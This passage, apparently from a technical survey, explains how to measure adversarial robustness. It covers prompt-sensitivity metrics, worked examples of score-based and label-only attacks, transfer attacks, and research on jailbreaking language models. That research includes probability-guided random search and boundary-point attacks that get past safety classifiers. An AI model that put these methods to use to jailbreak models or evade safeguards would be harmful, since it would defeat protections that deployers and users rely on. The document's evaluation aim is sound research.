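Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether classifiers that withstand small image changes also categorize images as people do. They took four ImageNet classifiers trained to withstand L∞ changes of 4/255 and used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two of the classifiers confidently labeled differently. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices on between 48.6%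 and 51.3% of the pictures made with it. The average had to be 50%, because each choice matched exactly one classifier in the pair, so the result shows only that none of the four did noticeably better than the others.

The results from 17 other robust models are more informative because those models had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures were deliberately difficult, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary photographs. Even so, these models clearly didn't match human judgement on changes larger than the small norm within which they scored well.

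### Features that an attacker cannot change

An attacker can't freely change every number in a table of data, because some describe fixed facts such as age. Suppose a lender uses the two-pixel classifier from earlier, with $x_1$ as the share of available credit that an applicant is using and $x_2$ as the applicant's age divided by 100. A positive score means refusal. The applicant at $(0.6,\,0.3)$ has a score of 0.5, and the smallest L2 change that reverses the decision is still 0.1. That change lowers credit use by 0.06 and makes the applicant eight years older. With age fixed, credit use has to fall by $0.5/3\approx0.17$ to reverse the decision. A test that ignored this restriction would make the model look much easier to fool than it is.

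Some features can change in only one direction; for example, an applicant can open another account but can't erase a past default. Others depend on each other, so a change in debt must also change the ratio of debt to income. Counts must be whole numbers, and categorical features must take one of a fixed set of values. To enforce these rules in PGD, a tester can change the projection step to return the nearest valid row instead of the nearest point within the norm bound. Rounding to a valid value may undo the attack, so the tester has to recheck the model's predicted label.

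L2 distance also depends on the units of each column. If a table records income in dollars, a change of 1 in income is trivial, but a change of 1 in the number of dependants is not. Switching from dollars to thousands of dollars changes the L2 distances without changing the model's decisions. Dividing each column by its typical spread makes the numbers comparable but doesn't show how much a change would hinder the attacker. The cost function that Lowd and Meek used for spam fits better because it can weight each feature separately and rule out some changes by giving them infinite weight. For yes-or-no features, Carlini and colleagues suggest counting changes with the L0 norm.

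Measuring the size of a change is of limited use for malware. The attacker needs the altered program to still run and do its damage, and doesn't care how many of the detector's features have changed. Some small changes to those features don't correspond to any working program, while completely rewriting the code may take the attacker no effort. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an imperfect detector can still be useful if it relies on features that are hard for the attacker to alter.

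## Measuring sensitivity to small changes in text

Text has no natural equivalent of the norms that measure changes to images, because a pixel can become slightly darker but a letter can only be replaced by another letter. The number of changed letters or words is also a poor guide to whether the meaning changed. Changing one letter in "The museum is not open" gives "The museum is now open", which means the opposite. "Visitors can't enter the museum" keeps the original meaning, although it has a different word in every position.

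Testers use several substitutes for a norm.

| Measure | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Character edits | Letters inserted, deleted or replaced | One edit can reverse the meaning |
| Word edits | Words inserted, deleted or replaced | Removing "not" costs the same as removing "the" |
| Embedding distance | How far apart a model places the two texts | Doesn't reliably follow meaning |
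| Class of change | Any change of an agreed kind, such as spacing or paraphrase | Someone has to check that the meaning survived |

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so the distance between two texts can be measured, as it can between two images. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) rewrote 12,000 instructions in five styles and measured how far each style moved the embedding. Adding ambiguity, with hedges such as "roughly", moved it least, by about 0.07 on average. Typing errors and irregular spacing moved it most, by about 0.36. A limit of 0.1 on this distance would usually allow the added ambiguity, which changes the task, and rule out the typing errors, which don't.

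A tester with the model's weights can also measure distance inside the target itself. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, compared the internal states $h_0$ and $h_1$ that two prompts with the same meaning produce at a given layer. To a first approximation, the difference in the log-probability of the next word $y$ obeys

$$|\Delta\log\pi(y)|\le\lVert\nabla_h\log\pi(y\mid h_0)\rVert\cdot\lVert h_1-h_0\rVert.$$

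In a small Llama model, the distance between the two states grew from almost zero to about 70 as the prompts passed through the layers. An image classifier instead brought pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. This may help explain why rewording matters, but a large upper bound only means that the output could change a lot, not that it does. The models in the study had at most four billion parameters.

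### Checking that the meaning survived

No measure of distance between texts tracks meaning well, so most studies choose a type of change and then check that it preserves meaning. The types least likely to alter meaning need little checking. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of a prompt, for example by replacing a colon with a dash, writing a label in capitals or numbering the options with Roman numerals. Their formal grammar defines in advance which layouts count as equivalent.

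Typing errors and paraphrases can damage a question, so researchers need to compare the changed version with the original. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) count a change as harmless if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to find it. For the four riskiest kinds of change, a model judge compared 2,400 pairs of questions and found five failures. These involved words that the question's logic depends on, such as a broken-up "greater than". Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and the judge agreed with them 94% of the time.

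Telling a language model to preserve meaning when it rewords a test question doesn't ensure that it will. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, told a language model to replace words with synonyms but keep technical terms. In the paper's example, a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, it changed the correct answer from "Hierarchy of needs", the name of Maslow's theory, to "Ladder of necessities". A model tested on the new version may get it wrong only because it doesn't recognise the bad paraphrase.

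### Four measures from one table

Suppose a tester asks a model five questions, each in four wordings, and marks each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong.

| Question | Original | Extra spaces | Typing errors | Paraphrase | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
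| **Accuracy** | **80%** | **80%** | **40%** | **60%** | **65%** |

Let $A_0$ be the accuracy with the original wording and $A_1,\dots,A_m$ the accuracy with each altered one. The *spread* is the gap between the best and worst wording:

$$\max_j A_j-\min_j A_j=80\%-40\%=40\text{ points}.$$

The *average drop* compares the original with the mean of the altered versions:

$$A_0-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m A_j=80\%-60\%=20\text{ points}.$$

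Both can miss changes that cancel out. Adding spaces left the accuracy at 80%, but the model lost question D and gained question E. The *flip share* catches this by counting the questions that the model gets right in some wordings and wrong in others. With $y_{ij}$ as the mark for question $i$ in wording $j$, and $N$ questions, it is

$$\frac1N\,\#\{i:\min_j y_{ij}<\max_j y_{ij}\}=\frac45=80\%.$$

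The last measure divides the variance of the marks between the questions and the wording. If $p_i$ is the share of wordings in which the model gets question $i$ right, and $\bar p$ is the overall average, then

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_i(p_i-\bar p)^2}_{\text{difficulty}}+\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{wording}}.$$

For the table, this gives $0.2275=0.065+0.1625$, so wording accounts for about 71% of the variance. Romanou and colleagues call this share the model's *brittleness*.

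The spread and the flip share can only grow as the tester tries more wordings, so a report has to state how many the tester used. The brittleness score is a share of the variance, so a nearly perfect model can score as very brittle. If a model answered 1,000 questions in ten wordings each and made a single mistake, its brittleness would be 90%, because only 10% of the tiny variance in its results would come from differences in difficulty between questions.

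### What changes in format can do

Testing every layout on every question takes many model runs, so Sclar and colleagues built FormatSpread, a search program that estimates the spread within a fixed number of runs.

1. The program samples a set of equivalent layouts from the grammar.
2. For each layout it keeps a probability distribution over the accuracy, based on the right and wrong answers so far.
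3. It draws one value from each distribution, tests the layout with the highest value on a small batch of new questions, and updates that layout's distribution.
4. When half the budget is gone, it starts looking for the worst layout in the same way, picking the lowest value each time.

Most of the testing therefore goes to layouts that might be the best or the worst. In tests of ten layouts on each of 53 tasks, a group of open models had a median spread of 7.5 percentage points between the best and worst layouts, and the largest spread was 76 points. These figures are lower bounds because so few layouts were tested. For GPT-3.5, a search over 320 layouts found a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56, at an average cost of less than $10 per task.

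A layout that suited one model often didn't suit another. In a comparison of two Llama 2 models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, when one led by at least two points in one layout, the other led by at least two points in a different layout about 14% of the time. Sclar and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the range of scores over several layouts, especially when comparing models.

Many tests give a model some solved examples before the real question. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character between those examples, using 30 punctuation marks and symbols. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, the gap between the best and worst separators was 18.3 to 29.4 points for three small open models. GPT-4o scored 78.59% with one separator and 32.97% with the worst. Its average over all 30 was 69.30%, with a standard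 deviation of 8.80 points. The worst score was therefore more than four standard deviations below the average, and most separators did far less harm than the gap suggests.

Larger models were no less sensitive in that study. On a test of common sense, the spread in scores was 29.1 points for the smaller Llama 3.1 model and 40 points for one almost nine times as large. Telling the model which separator to expect helped, raising one Qwen model's MMLU score by 14.2 points.

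### Typing errors, synonyms and paraphrases

Romanou and colleagues released Brittlebench in March 2026 and revised it in October. They applied four groups of changes to six multiple-choice tests. Word-level changes include typing errors, stray spaces and missing small words. Padding puts spaces, quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt. Added context gives the model a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanation. The fourth group is paraphrasing. The table shows how many points each model lost under the most damaging change in each group.

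| Model | Original accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64% | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 73.97% | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.53% | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 43.48% | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Paraphrasing hardly changed Claude Opus 4.5's score, but runs of extra spaces between characters lowered it by 6.49 points and typing errors by 4.28. Adding five spaces at each end of the prompt raised it by 1.46 points. Asking the model to reason step by step made it more accurate but only slightly reduced the average drop under three word-level changes, from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Wording accounted for more than a quarter of the variance in the two commercial models' answers and roughly half in most of the open ones.

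The word-level figures overstate what an ordinary user would experience. The default setting gives each word a 50% chance of a typing error, so the test text has far more errors than most messages. The word-level group also contains six kinds of change, while the others contain three each, so its worst result will tend to be worse than theirs. In a separate test of code writing, scores nearly collapsed because the models copied the broken spacing into their programs, which then wouldn't run.

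Kostić and colleagues tested 23 models on rewritten questions. On MMLU, replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 7.72 points, while rearranging sentences without changing the words lowered it by 1.64 points. They conclude that models depend more on familiar words than on grammar. The ranking of the models changed little on MMLU but was less stable on a reading test and a medical one.

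Synonyms had a large effect, while Claude and Qwen lost very little under paraphrase. One likely reason for the difference is that Kostić and colleagues also rewrote the answer options, including names such as Maslow's hierarchy, while Romanou and colleagues paraphrased only the questions. If so, part of the 7.72-point loss comes from changes in meaning. Kostić and colleagues also found that larger models lost more on MMLU, but the smallest models already scored close to chance, so their scores had little room to fall.

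Some apparent sensitivity comes from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and found that much of the variation came from rigid scoring rules, which mark a correct answer wrong if it uses different words. Using a model as the judge reduced the variation substantially, but the judge's verdicts can also change with the wording of its own prompt. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), one judge reached the same majority verdict under two equivalent prompts on eight of ten questions, and another did so on seven. Ten questions are too few to estimate a precise rate, but they show why a tester should keep the judge's prompt fixed while varying the target's.

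### Repeating the unchanged prompt

A model may answer the same prompt differently because it picks its words at random. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that taking one response per prompt mixes this randomness with the effect of wording and can make wording look more important than it is. Romanou and colleagues ran each question once in each wording, so they describe the share they attribute to wording as an upper bound. They set Claude's temperature to zero, but the test by Monteuuis and colleagues showed that this doesn't guarantee identical answers.

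The control is to run the original prompt several times without changing it. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time in the original wording and 50% of the time with typing errors. One run of each will disagree 50% of the time. Two runs of the original will disagree 32% of the time, and two runs of the misspelled version 50%, which averages 41%. Only the remaining nine percentage points come from the wording. In general, if the two rates are $p$ and $q$,

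$$\underbrace{p(1-q)+q(1-p)}_{\text{different wordings}}-\underbrace{\left[p(1-p)+q(1-q)\right]}_{\text{same wording, on average}}=(p-q)^2.$$

The spread needs a control even more, because it depends only on the highest and lowest scores. If a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, whatever the wording, testing ten wordings once each will still give an average spread of about 14 points. The spread across ten runs of the unchanged prompt shows how much of the result is due to chance.

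A tester who runs every wording several times can divide the variance into variance between questions, between wordings of the same question, and between runs of the same wording. If $p_{ij}$ is the chance of a right answer to question $i$ in wording $j$, the wording term is the variance of $p_{ij}$ between wordings, averaged over questions. The term for randomness between runs is the average of $p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$.

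As a control, *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for models that review scientific papers, reran the original prompts on the same 30 papers and compared the results with those from altered prompts. When the task was to find flaws, the altered prompts caused no more disagreement than a second run of the originals.

Wording had a clear effect in *When Stability Fails* (2026), which asked models to rank genes using the same data and two similar prompts. Some models gave very different lists for the two prompts, and randomness doesn't explain the difference, because repeating either prompt produced almost the same list each time. However, one prompt stressed statistical significance and the other stressed the size of the effect, so the models may have been following slightly different instructions.

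### Being right every time

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, combined repeats and variants in one score. They wrote questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture, and grouped them into 136 families of four closely related prompts. Each of 18 models answered every prompt six times. If a model gets prompt $j$ right $c_j$ times out of six, its score for the family is

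$$\prod_{j=1}^{4}\frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}},$$

the estimated chance that four runs of each prompt, 16 answers in all, are all correct. The rule is harsh. One wrong answer out of 24 lowers the family's score from 100% to 33%, because only five of the 15 ways to choose four runs of that prompt avoid the mistake.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try but averaged 85.8% under this rule. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%. Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 93.4% to 73.7%.

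Gemini 4 Carbon scored 95.6% on a single try and 93.8% when it had to answer the same prompt correctly four times. Requiring it to do this for all four prompts in a family lowered the score to 80.5%. If its failures on the four prompts were unrelated, the expected score would be $0.938^4$, or 77.4%. Most of the fall therefore comes from giving the model more chances to fail, as it would with four unrelated questions of the same difficulty, rather than from sensitivity to wording.

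Besides changing the wording, the variants may rename objects or rearrange a picture, and the correct answer may change. Images appear in 58% of the prompts, and errors in reading images account for 73% of the wrong answers. On text-only families, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97%. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model failed during development, so ordinary easy questions would probably produce higher scores. The exam measures well whether a model can handle a simple task every time, but it gives only a loose upper limit on the effect of wording.

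### From accidental changes to a deliberate search

The average drop describes what happens to users who make typing errors by accident, while an attacker looks for the worst case. In the table of five questions, the worst single wording still left the model with 40% accuracy. An attacker who can pick a different wording for each question leaves it with

$$\frac1N\sum_i\min_j y_{ij}=\frac15=20\%.$$

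This difference matters in practice because few wordings are bad for every question. In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) found that the interaction between wording and question accounted for 54% of the variability on individual questions. Sadrieh also cites a study by Cao and colleagues in which the gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama 2 70B reached 45 points, with the worst scoring 9.38%.

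Even rare failures matter to an attacker who can try many rewordings, as Best-of-N Jailbreaking does with random changes to the text. An attacker can also combine changes. When Romanou and colleagues applied two changes in a row to the input of one Qwen model, the loss reached about 45%, far more than either change caused alone.

### Refusals

Nearly all of these results measure whether answers are correct, and there is little evidence on refusals. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) concludes that testing each harmful request in only one standard wording underestimates how much a model's safety depends on the wording. The researchers wrote the alternative wordings in advance, checked that each kept the original intent, and sent the same ones to every model. A judge recorded separately whether the model refused and whether the response contained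 usable harmful content.

Small changes in wording may also affect whether a model refuses a harmless request. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that the usual tests for excessive refusal judge each prompt on its own. On such a test, a 10% refusal rate could mean that the model refuses a tenth of the requests however they are worded, or that it refuses every request in a tenth of its wordings. Rephrasing would help the user only in the second case. The study therefore tests groups of paraphrases with the same intent.

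Kelly and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of their harmless questions, mostly in a few families of questions. This suggests that a question's content affects whether the model refuses, but doesn't show how much its wording does. When testing wording, it is especially important to repeat the unchanged request as well, because a model that refuses once may comply on a later try, as Llama 2 7B did.

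We don't yet know whether models that are sensitive to typing errors are also easy to attack. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, treats resistance to attack and sensitivity to rewording as separate properties, and there seems to be no study that measures both on the same models and compares them. A link is plausible for attacks that make random changes to text, because they exploit the same instability. It is less obvious for attacks that use persuasion or a fictional setting, because these change the content of the prompt. A direct test would measure the flip share on harmless questions and ASR@k under a fixed attack for a few dozen models. It would also have to compare models of similar ability, since newer models may do better on both measures for unrelated reasons.

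## Measuring how much the attacker must know

The number of attempts an attack takes and the size of the input change it needs both depend on what the attacker knows. The labels white-box, grey-box and black-box are too coarse to measure that knowledge. One grey-box attacker may know the architecture but be unable to send queries, while another can send queries but knows nothing else. It is more useful to split knowledge into parts that a tester can add or remove separately.

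| What the attacker has | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Weights | Computing exact gradients, practising in private, altering the model |
| Output scores | Seeing whether a change helped, even if the answer stayed the same |
| Labels or text only | Seeing only whether the answer changed |
| A similar model, but no queries | Building an attack on one model and using it on another |
| Training data, or data like it | Training a substitute for the target |
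| The defence's design | Aiming the attack at its weak points |
| Human expertise | Choosing a method and adapting it |

*SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) sorted 164 published attacks on image classifiers by whether the attacker can query the target, how much each reply reveals, how closely the attacker's data matches the target's training data, and how much data the attacker has. Nobody had studied an attacker with plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's, although this may be the most realistic case. Only one attack was designed for services that return scores for just the top few labels, as many commercial services do.

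### Changing one thing at a time

To measure how much a piece of knowledge helps an attacker, a tester runs the exercise with and without it, keeping the goals, judge and computing budget the same. The tester can then compare the success rates after the same number of queries, the number of queries needed to reach the same success rate, or the size of the input change needed.

In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how much one picture from the target class helps an attacker. They tried to make a classifier give an image a particular wrong label, chosen at random. Starting from the image, they moved every pixel value up or down by the same amount, towards a second picture, and checked whether the classifier gave the chosen label at any point along the way. They compared using a second picture from the chosen class with using one from outside it.

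| Test set | Picture from another class | Picture from the chosen class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 21.5% | 38.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 3.6% | 11.9% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 0.5% | 10.1% |

The right picture nearly doubled the success rate with ten classes and raised it about nineteenfold with a thousand. These rates count successes with changes of any size, so they measure how often the attacker finds a usable starting direction, not how often the finished attack stays within a small limit on the change.

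How much one piece of knowledge helps an attacker depends on what else the attacker has. Suppose an attack succeeds on 20% of goals with no help, 60% with a similar model to practise on, 70% with output scores and 75% with both. The similar model raises the success rate by 40 percentage points for an attacker who has nothing else, but by only 5 for one who already sees the scores. A tester should therefore measure the effect of giving each piece of knowledge to an attacker who has little else, and of removing it from an attacker who has all the others.

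Expertise is the hardest part to vary, because it is partly built into attack programs. *Square Attack*, which needs only scores, builds on the knowledge that image networks are sensitive to blocks of uniform colour. With the same access to one ImageNet model, changing square blocks of pixels took an average of 73 queries per image, while changing the same number of scattered pixels, each with its own random sign, took 401. Brunner (2022), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Image Classifiers With Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, likewise reduced queries by using general knowledge of what natural images look like.

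### Estimating gradients from scores

An attacker who sees a model's scores can estimate the gradient without having the weights. For example, an attacker could do this for the two-pixel classifier from the section on images, whose score is $s(x)=3x_1-4x_2-0.1$, without seeing the formula.

1. The original image, $(0.6,\,0.3)$, gets a score of 0.50.
2. With the first pixel brightened by 0.01, the score is 0.53, so the slope for that pixel is $0.03/0.01=3$.
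3. With only the second pixel brightened by 0.01, the score is 0.46, so its slope is $-4$.

The two-step attack in that section would need six queries for the gradients and a seventh to check the final label. In general, each step needs a new gradient, which takes one query per input value plus one for the starting point. That is 3,073 queries per step for a CIFAR-10 image and 150,529 for a 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet image.

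Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, made this much cheaper by testing random directions instead of single pixels. For each direction $u_i$, the attacker shifts the image slightly along it and slightly against it, then compares the two scores. With $m$ directions and a shift of size $\sigma$, the estimated gradient is

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{2m\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[s(x+\sigma u_i)-s(x-\sigma u_i)\right]u_i.$$

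In the two-pixel example, the direction $(1,\,0.5)$ contributes $(1,\,0.5)$, which has the wrong sign for the second pixel. The direction $(-0.5,\,1)$ contributes $(2.75,\,-5.5)$. Their average is $(1.875,\,-2.5)$, which has the right signs, and an attack with an L∞ budget uses only the signs. This took four queries, so the method saves no queries on two pixels.

For large images, a rough estimate is good enough and takes far fewer queries. With $m$ random directions and $n$ input values, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is roughly $\sqrt{m/n}$ when $m$ is much smaller than $n$. With 50 directions and an ImageNet picture, that is about 0.018, so a small step makes only 1.8% of the progress of an equal step along the true gradient. But the estimate takes 100 queries instead of 150,529, so the attacker makes about 27 times as much progress per query. Over many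 steps, the errors partly cancel while the progress adds up.

Ilyas and colleagues attacked one ImageNet classifier with three levels of feedback. At each level, they tried to make it output a randomly chosen wrong label, with an L∞ limit of 0.05 on the change to the image. The last column gives the cost of the queries at $2.40 per 1,000, a price they quote for a commercial image service.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries | Cost per image |
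|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

Hiding the scores meant the attack needed more than 200 times as many queries. The label-only attack had to estimate a score by sending many noisy copies of the image and measuring how often the target label appeared. The three attacks use different methods, so the ratio describes the techniques of 2018 and is not a fixed effect of hiding scores.

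*Square Attack*, from the following year, searches at random instead of estimating gradients. It recolours a randomly placed square, keeps the change if it brings the image closer to a wrong label, and tries another. With the same L∞ limit, successful attacks on three ImageNet models averaged 197, 73 and 31 queries. The median on the third model was one query, so the striped pattern the attack starts with was enough for at least half of the images. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the 11,550 above, because Square Attack accepted any wrong label and Ilyas and colleagues needed a particular one.

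A low query count can also omit queries made while training the attacker. In *RL-ATTACK*, a study of attacks on language models, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cut the accuracy of text classifiers to about 2% within 20 queries per text. They had first trained the attacker on the classifier's training data, using scores from that same classifier, and the count excludes those training queries. The figure of 20 therefore applies to an attacker who can practise freely on a copy of the target, while an outsider would have to count the practice queries too.

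### Searching along the boundary with labels alone

An attacker who sees only labels learns nothing from most queries, because the model still labels an ordinary cat picture "cat" after a small change. Label-only attacks therefore search close to the decision boundary, where small changes alter the label, as *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains.

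*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) describes a method that starts from an image with the wrong label and gradually brings it closer to the original.

1. Search the line between the two images for the boundary, halving the interval with each query.
2. At the boundary, make many tiny random changes and record which ones get the wrong label. The average of the successful changes minus the unsuccessful ones points away from the original class.
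3. Take a step in that direction, halving its length until the new image has the wrong label.
4. Search the line back towards the original image for the boundary, and repeat.

The two-pixel classifier labels the original, $(0.6,\,0.3)$, a cat and the attacker's starting point, $(0,\,0.3)$, a dog. The first search finds the boundary at about $(0.433,\,0.3)$, a distance of 0.167 from the original. Suppose the random changes reveal the exact direction, $(-0.6,\,0.8)$. A step of 0.167 in that direction leads to about $(0.333,\,0.433)$. The search back towards the original then meets the boundary at $(0.5,\,0.35)$, a distance of 0.112 from the original, which is already close to the true minimum of 0.1.

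The table gives the median L2 distance that HopSkipJump reached on two networks of the same type.

| Test set and aim | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any wrong label | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, a chosen label | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet, any wrong label | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, a chosen label | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

On CIFAR-10, gradient attacks with full access reached an average distance of 0.33 for a chosen label. HopSkipJump came close to that with 5,000 to 10,000 queries, so that many queries were about as useful to the attacker as access to the weights. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump was still far behind full access after 25,000 queries when the label was chosen. The paper says the attack matched full access after 10,000 to 15,000 queries, but it compares HopSkipJump's results for any wrong label with full-access results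 for a chosen label, which is a harder task.

Attackers who could see a model's scores still had a large advantage in 2023. Suya and colleagues report that the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time within 10,000 queries, while attacks that saw all the scores succeeded almost every time. Label-only attacks have continued to improve. In September 2026, Yuan and colleagues tested their label-only attack with budgets of only 500 to 5,000 queries, and it succeeded more often than five rival attacks at every budget on all three test sets.

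### Transfer attacks

An attacker who can't query the target at all can attack a similar model in private and send the result to the target. Whether this works depends mainly on how well the two models' decision boundaries line up. For linear classifiers the effect is easy to calculate. If $d$ is the distance from the image to the target's boundary and $\theta$ is the angle between the two models' gradients, a change aimed using the substitute has to have a length of

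$$\frac{d}{\cos\theta}.$$

The two-pixel classifier has weights $(3,\,-4)$ and a distance of 0.1. With a substitute whose weights are $(4,\,-3)$, the cosine is 0.96, so the attacker needs a change of 0.104 instead of 0.1. If the cosine were 0.1, the attacker would need ten times the minimum change. A larger change can therefore make up for a poor substitute, as it probably did for Szegedy and colleagues' digits.

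The decision boundaries of the substitute and target models tend to be more similar when the two models learned from similar data. Attackers can improve their chances by attacking several substitutes at once or by randomly altering the image during the search. Both methods help keep the result from depending on the quirks of one model. Getting any wrong label is much easier than getting a chosen one, and targets trained on attacked images are harder to fool.

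The success rate of a transfer attack also depends on how long it runs. Suya and colleagues found that most researchers had compared these attacks after a fixed number of steps, usually ten when the goal was any wrong label. When they ran the attacks for longer, one attack's success rate rose from below 20% to nearly 80%. In another comparison, one attack was slightly behind after the same number of steps but came out ahead when each attack had 30 minutes per batch, because it was almost twice as fast. Keeping the computing budget fixed therefore means fixing the time or the cost.

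An attacker who cannot query the target has trouble knowing when to stop. In these tests, the attacks succeeded on the attacker's own models almost immediately, but their success on the target kept rising long afterwards. Against one robust target, success peaked after about ten steps, even though the attack seemed to keep improving on the attacker's models until the end. A tester who checks every step against the target and reports the best one has queried the target, so the result no longer describes an attacker who can't.

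Some attackers use queries to build the substitute model. Suya and colleagues cite a method for copying CIFAR-10 models that needs at least four million queries. The attacker builds the substitute only once, so a report should count these queries separately from those used in each attack.

### A ranking that depended on extra models

Using substitute models alongside queries changes which comparisons between attacks are fair. Suya and colleagues re-examined ODS-RGF, a 2020 attack that uses four substitute models to choose promising changes and then tests them on the target. In its developers' original comparison, ODS-RGF needed fewer queries than Square Attack, which uses no substitutes.

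Suya and colleagues combined Square Attack with the same four models, using the simplest method they could think of. They tried a transfer attack first and ran Square Attack only on the images where the transfer attack failed.

| Attack | Substitute models | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | None | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Four | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Transfer, then Square Attack | Four | 100% | 117 |

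With equal knowledge, ODS-RGF needed more than ten times as many queries as its rival. It had appeared to need about half as many because the original comparison mixed the effect of the new method with that of the four substitute models. The figure of 117 queries also leaves out the computing time spent on the substitute models, which matters to an attacker who has little computing power but can query freely.

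### Language models and token probabilities

For a chat model, the closest equivalent of a score is the probability it assigns to each possible next *token*, a word or part of a word. Some services return these probabilities, while others return only text. Writers on image attacks would call both kinds of access black-box, but *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls access to token probabilities grey-box, so readers need to check which definition a report uses.

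In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) used these probabilities to guide a random search for jailbreaks. On Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model, a fixed prompt succeeded on none of 50 requests. Adding the search raised the success rate to 50%. Starting each search from a result that had worked on an easier request raised it to 100% and required no more access to the model.

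This last improvement came from reusing what the attacker had already learned. The increase from 0% to 50% isn't due only to seeing the probabilities, because the search also made up to 10,000 tries per run, while the fixed prompt was tried only once. A proper control would make the same number of random changes without seeing the probabilities and judge the resulting answers.

The same study reports a 100% success rate at all three levels of access it lists: full access, token probabilities and text only. The extra information may still help an attacker, because the researchers used a different attack for each group of models, and the text-only attacks on Claude relied on a feature of its API that gave users some control over the reply. All the models are from 2024 or earlier, so the success rates are of historical interest.

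In February 2026, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that one bit of feedback per query was enough to get past newer safety classifiers deployed to protect models, though the search set off many flags that an operator could notice.

Attackers also differ in the helper models they use. Hong and colleagues ran one attack on Qwen3-8B with four helpers, each writing part of the prompt, and kept the requests and judge the same. The success rate ranged from 27% to 61%. It was highest with Vicuna-13B, an old model that never refused to take part. With GPT-5.2, which refused 14% of the time, it was 42%. For 88% of requests, the attack succeeded with at least one of the four helpers, but an attacker who tries all four also gets four times as many attempts.

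### Open models and white-box attacks

Comparing open models with closed ones doesn't show how much access to the weights helps an attacker, because the models can also differ in how easy they are to attack without it. Hong and colleagues, whose results were updated in 2026, ran the same 16 black-box attacks on six models that they reached through an API and five smaller ones that they ran themselves. The average success rate was 26.5% on the first group and 36.8% on the second.

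The attackers had the same access to both groups, so access to the weights can't explain the gap. Before any attack, the smaller models gave harmful answers to 36.0% of the requests, compared with 10.3% for the others. The attacks turned safe answers into harmful ones about equally often in both groups (20.4% and 21.2%). They also turned harmful answers into safe ones far more often on the smaller models, in some cases because the model couldn't understand the rewritten request. One of the six API models, DeepSeek-V3, has publicly available weights, so "black-box" here describes how the researchers used the models, not whether they are closed.

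A tester has to compare black-box and white-box attacks on the same model to isolate how much the weights help an attacker. Hong and colleagues tested the five smaller models with four attacks that need the weights. The table shows the best black-box result and the best white-box result.

| Model | No attack | Best of 16 black-box attacks | Best of 4 white-box attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 55.2% | 71.0% | 81.1% |
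| Yi-1.5-6B | 52.0% | 85.0% | 96.0% |
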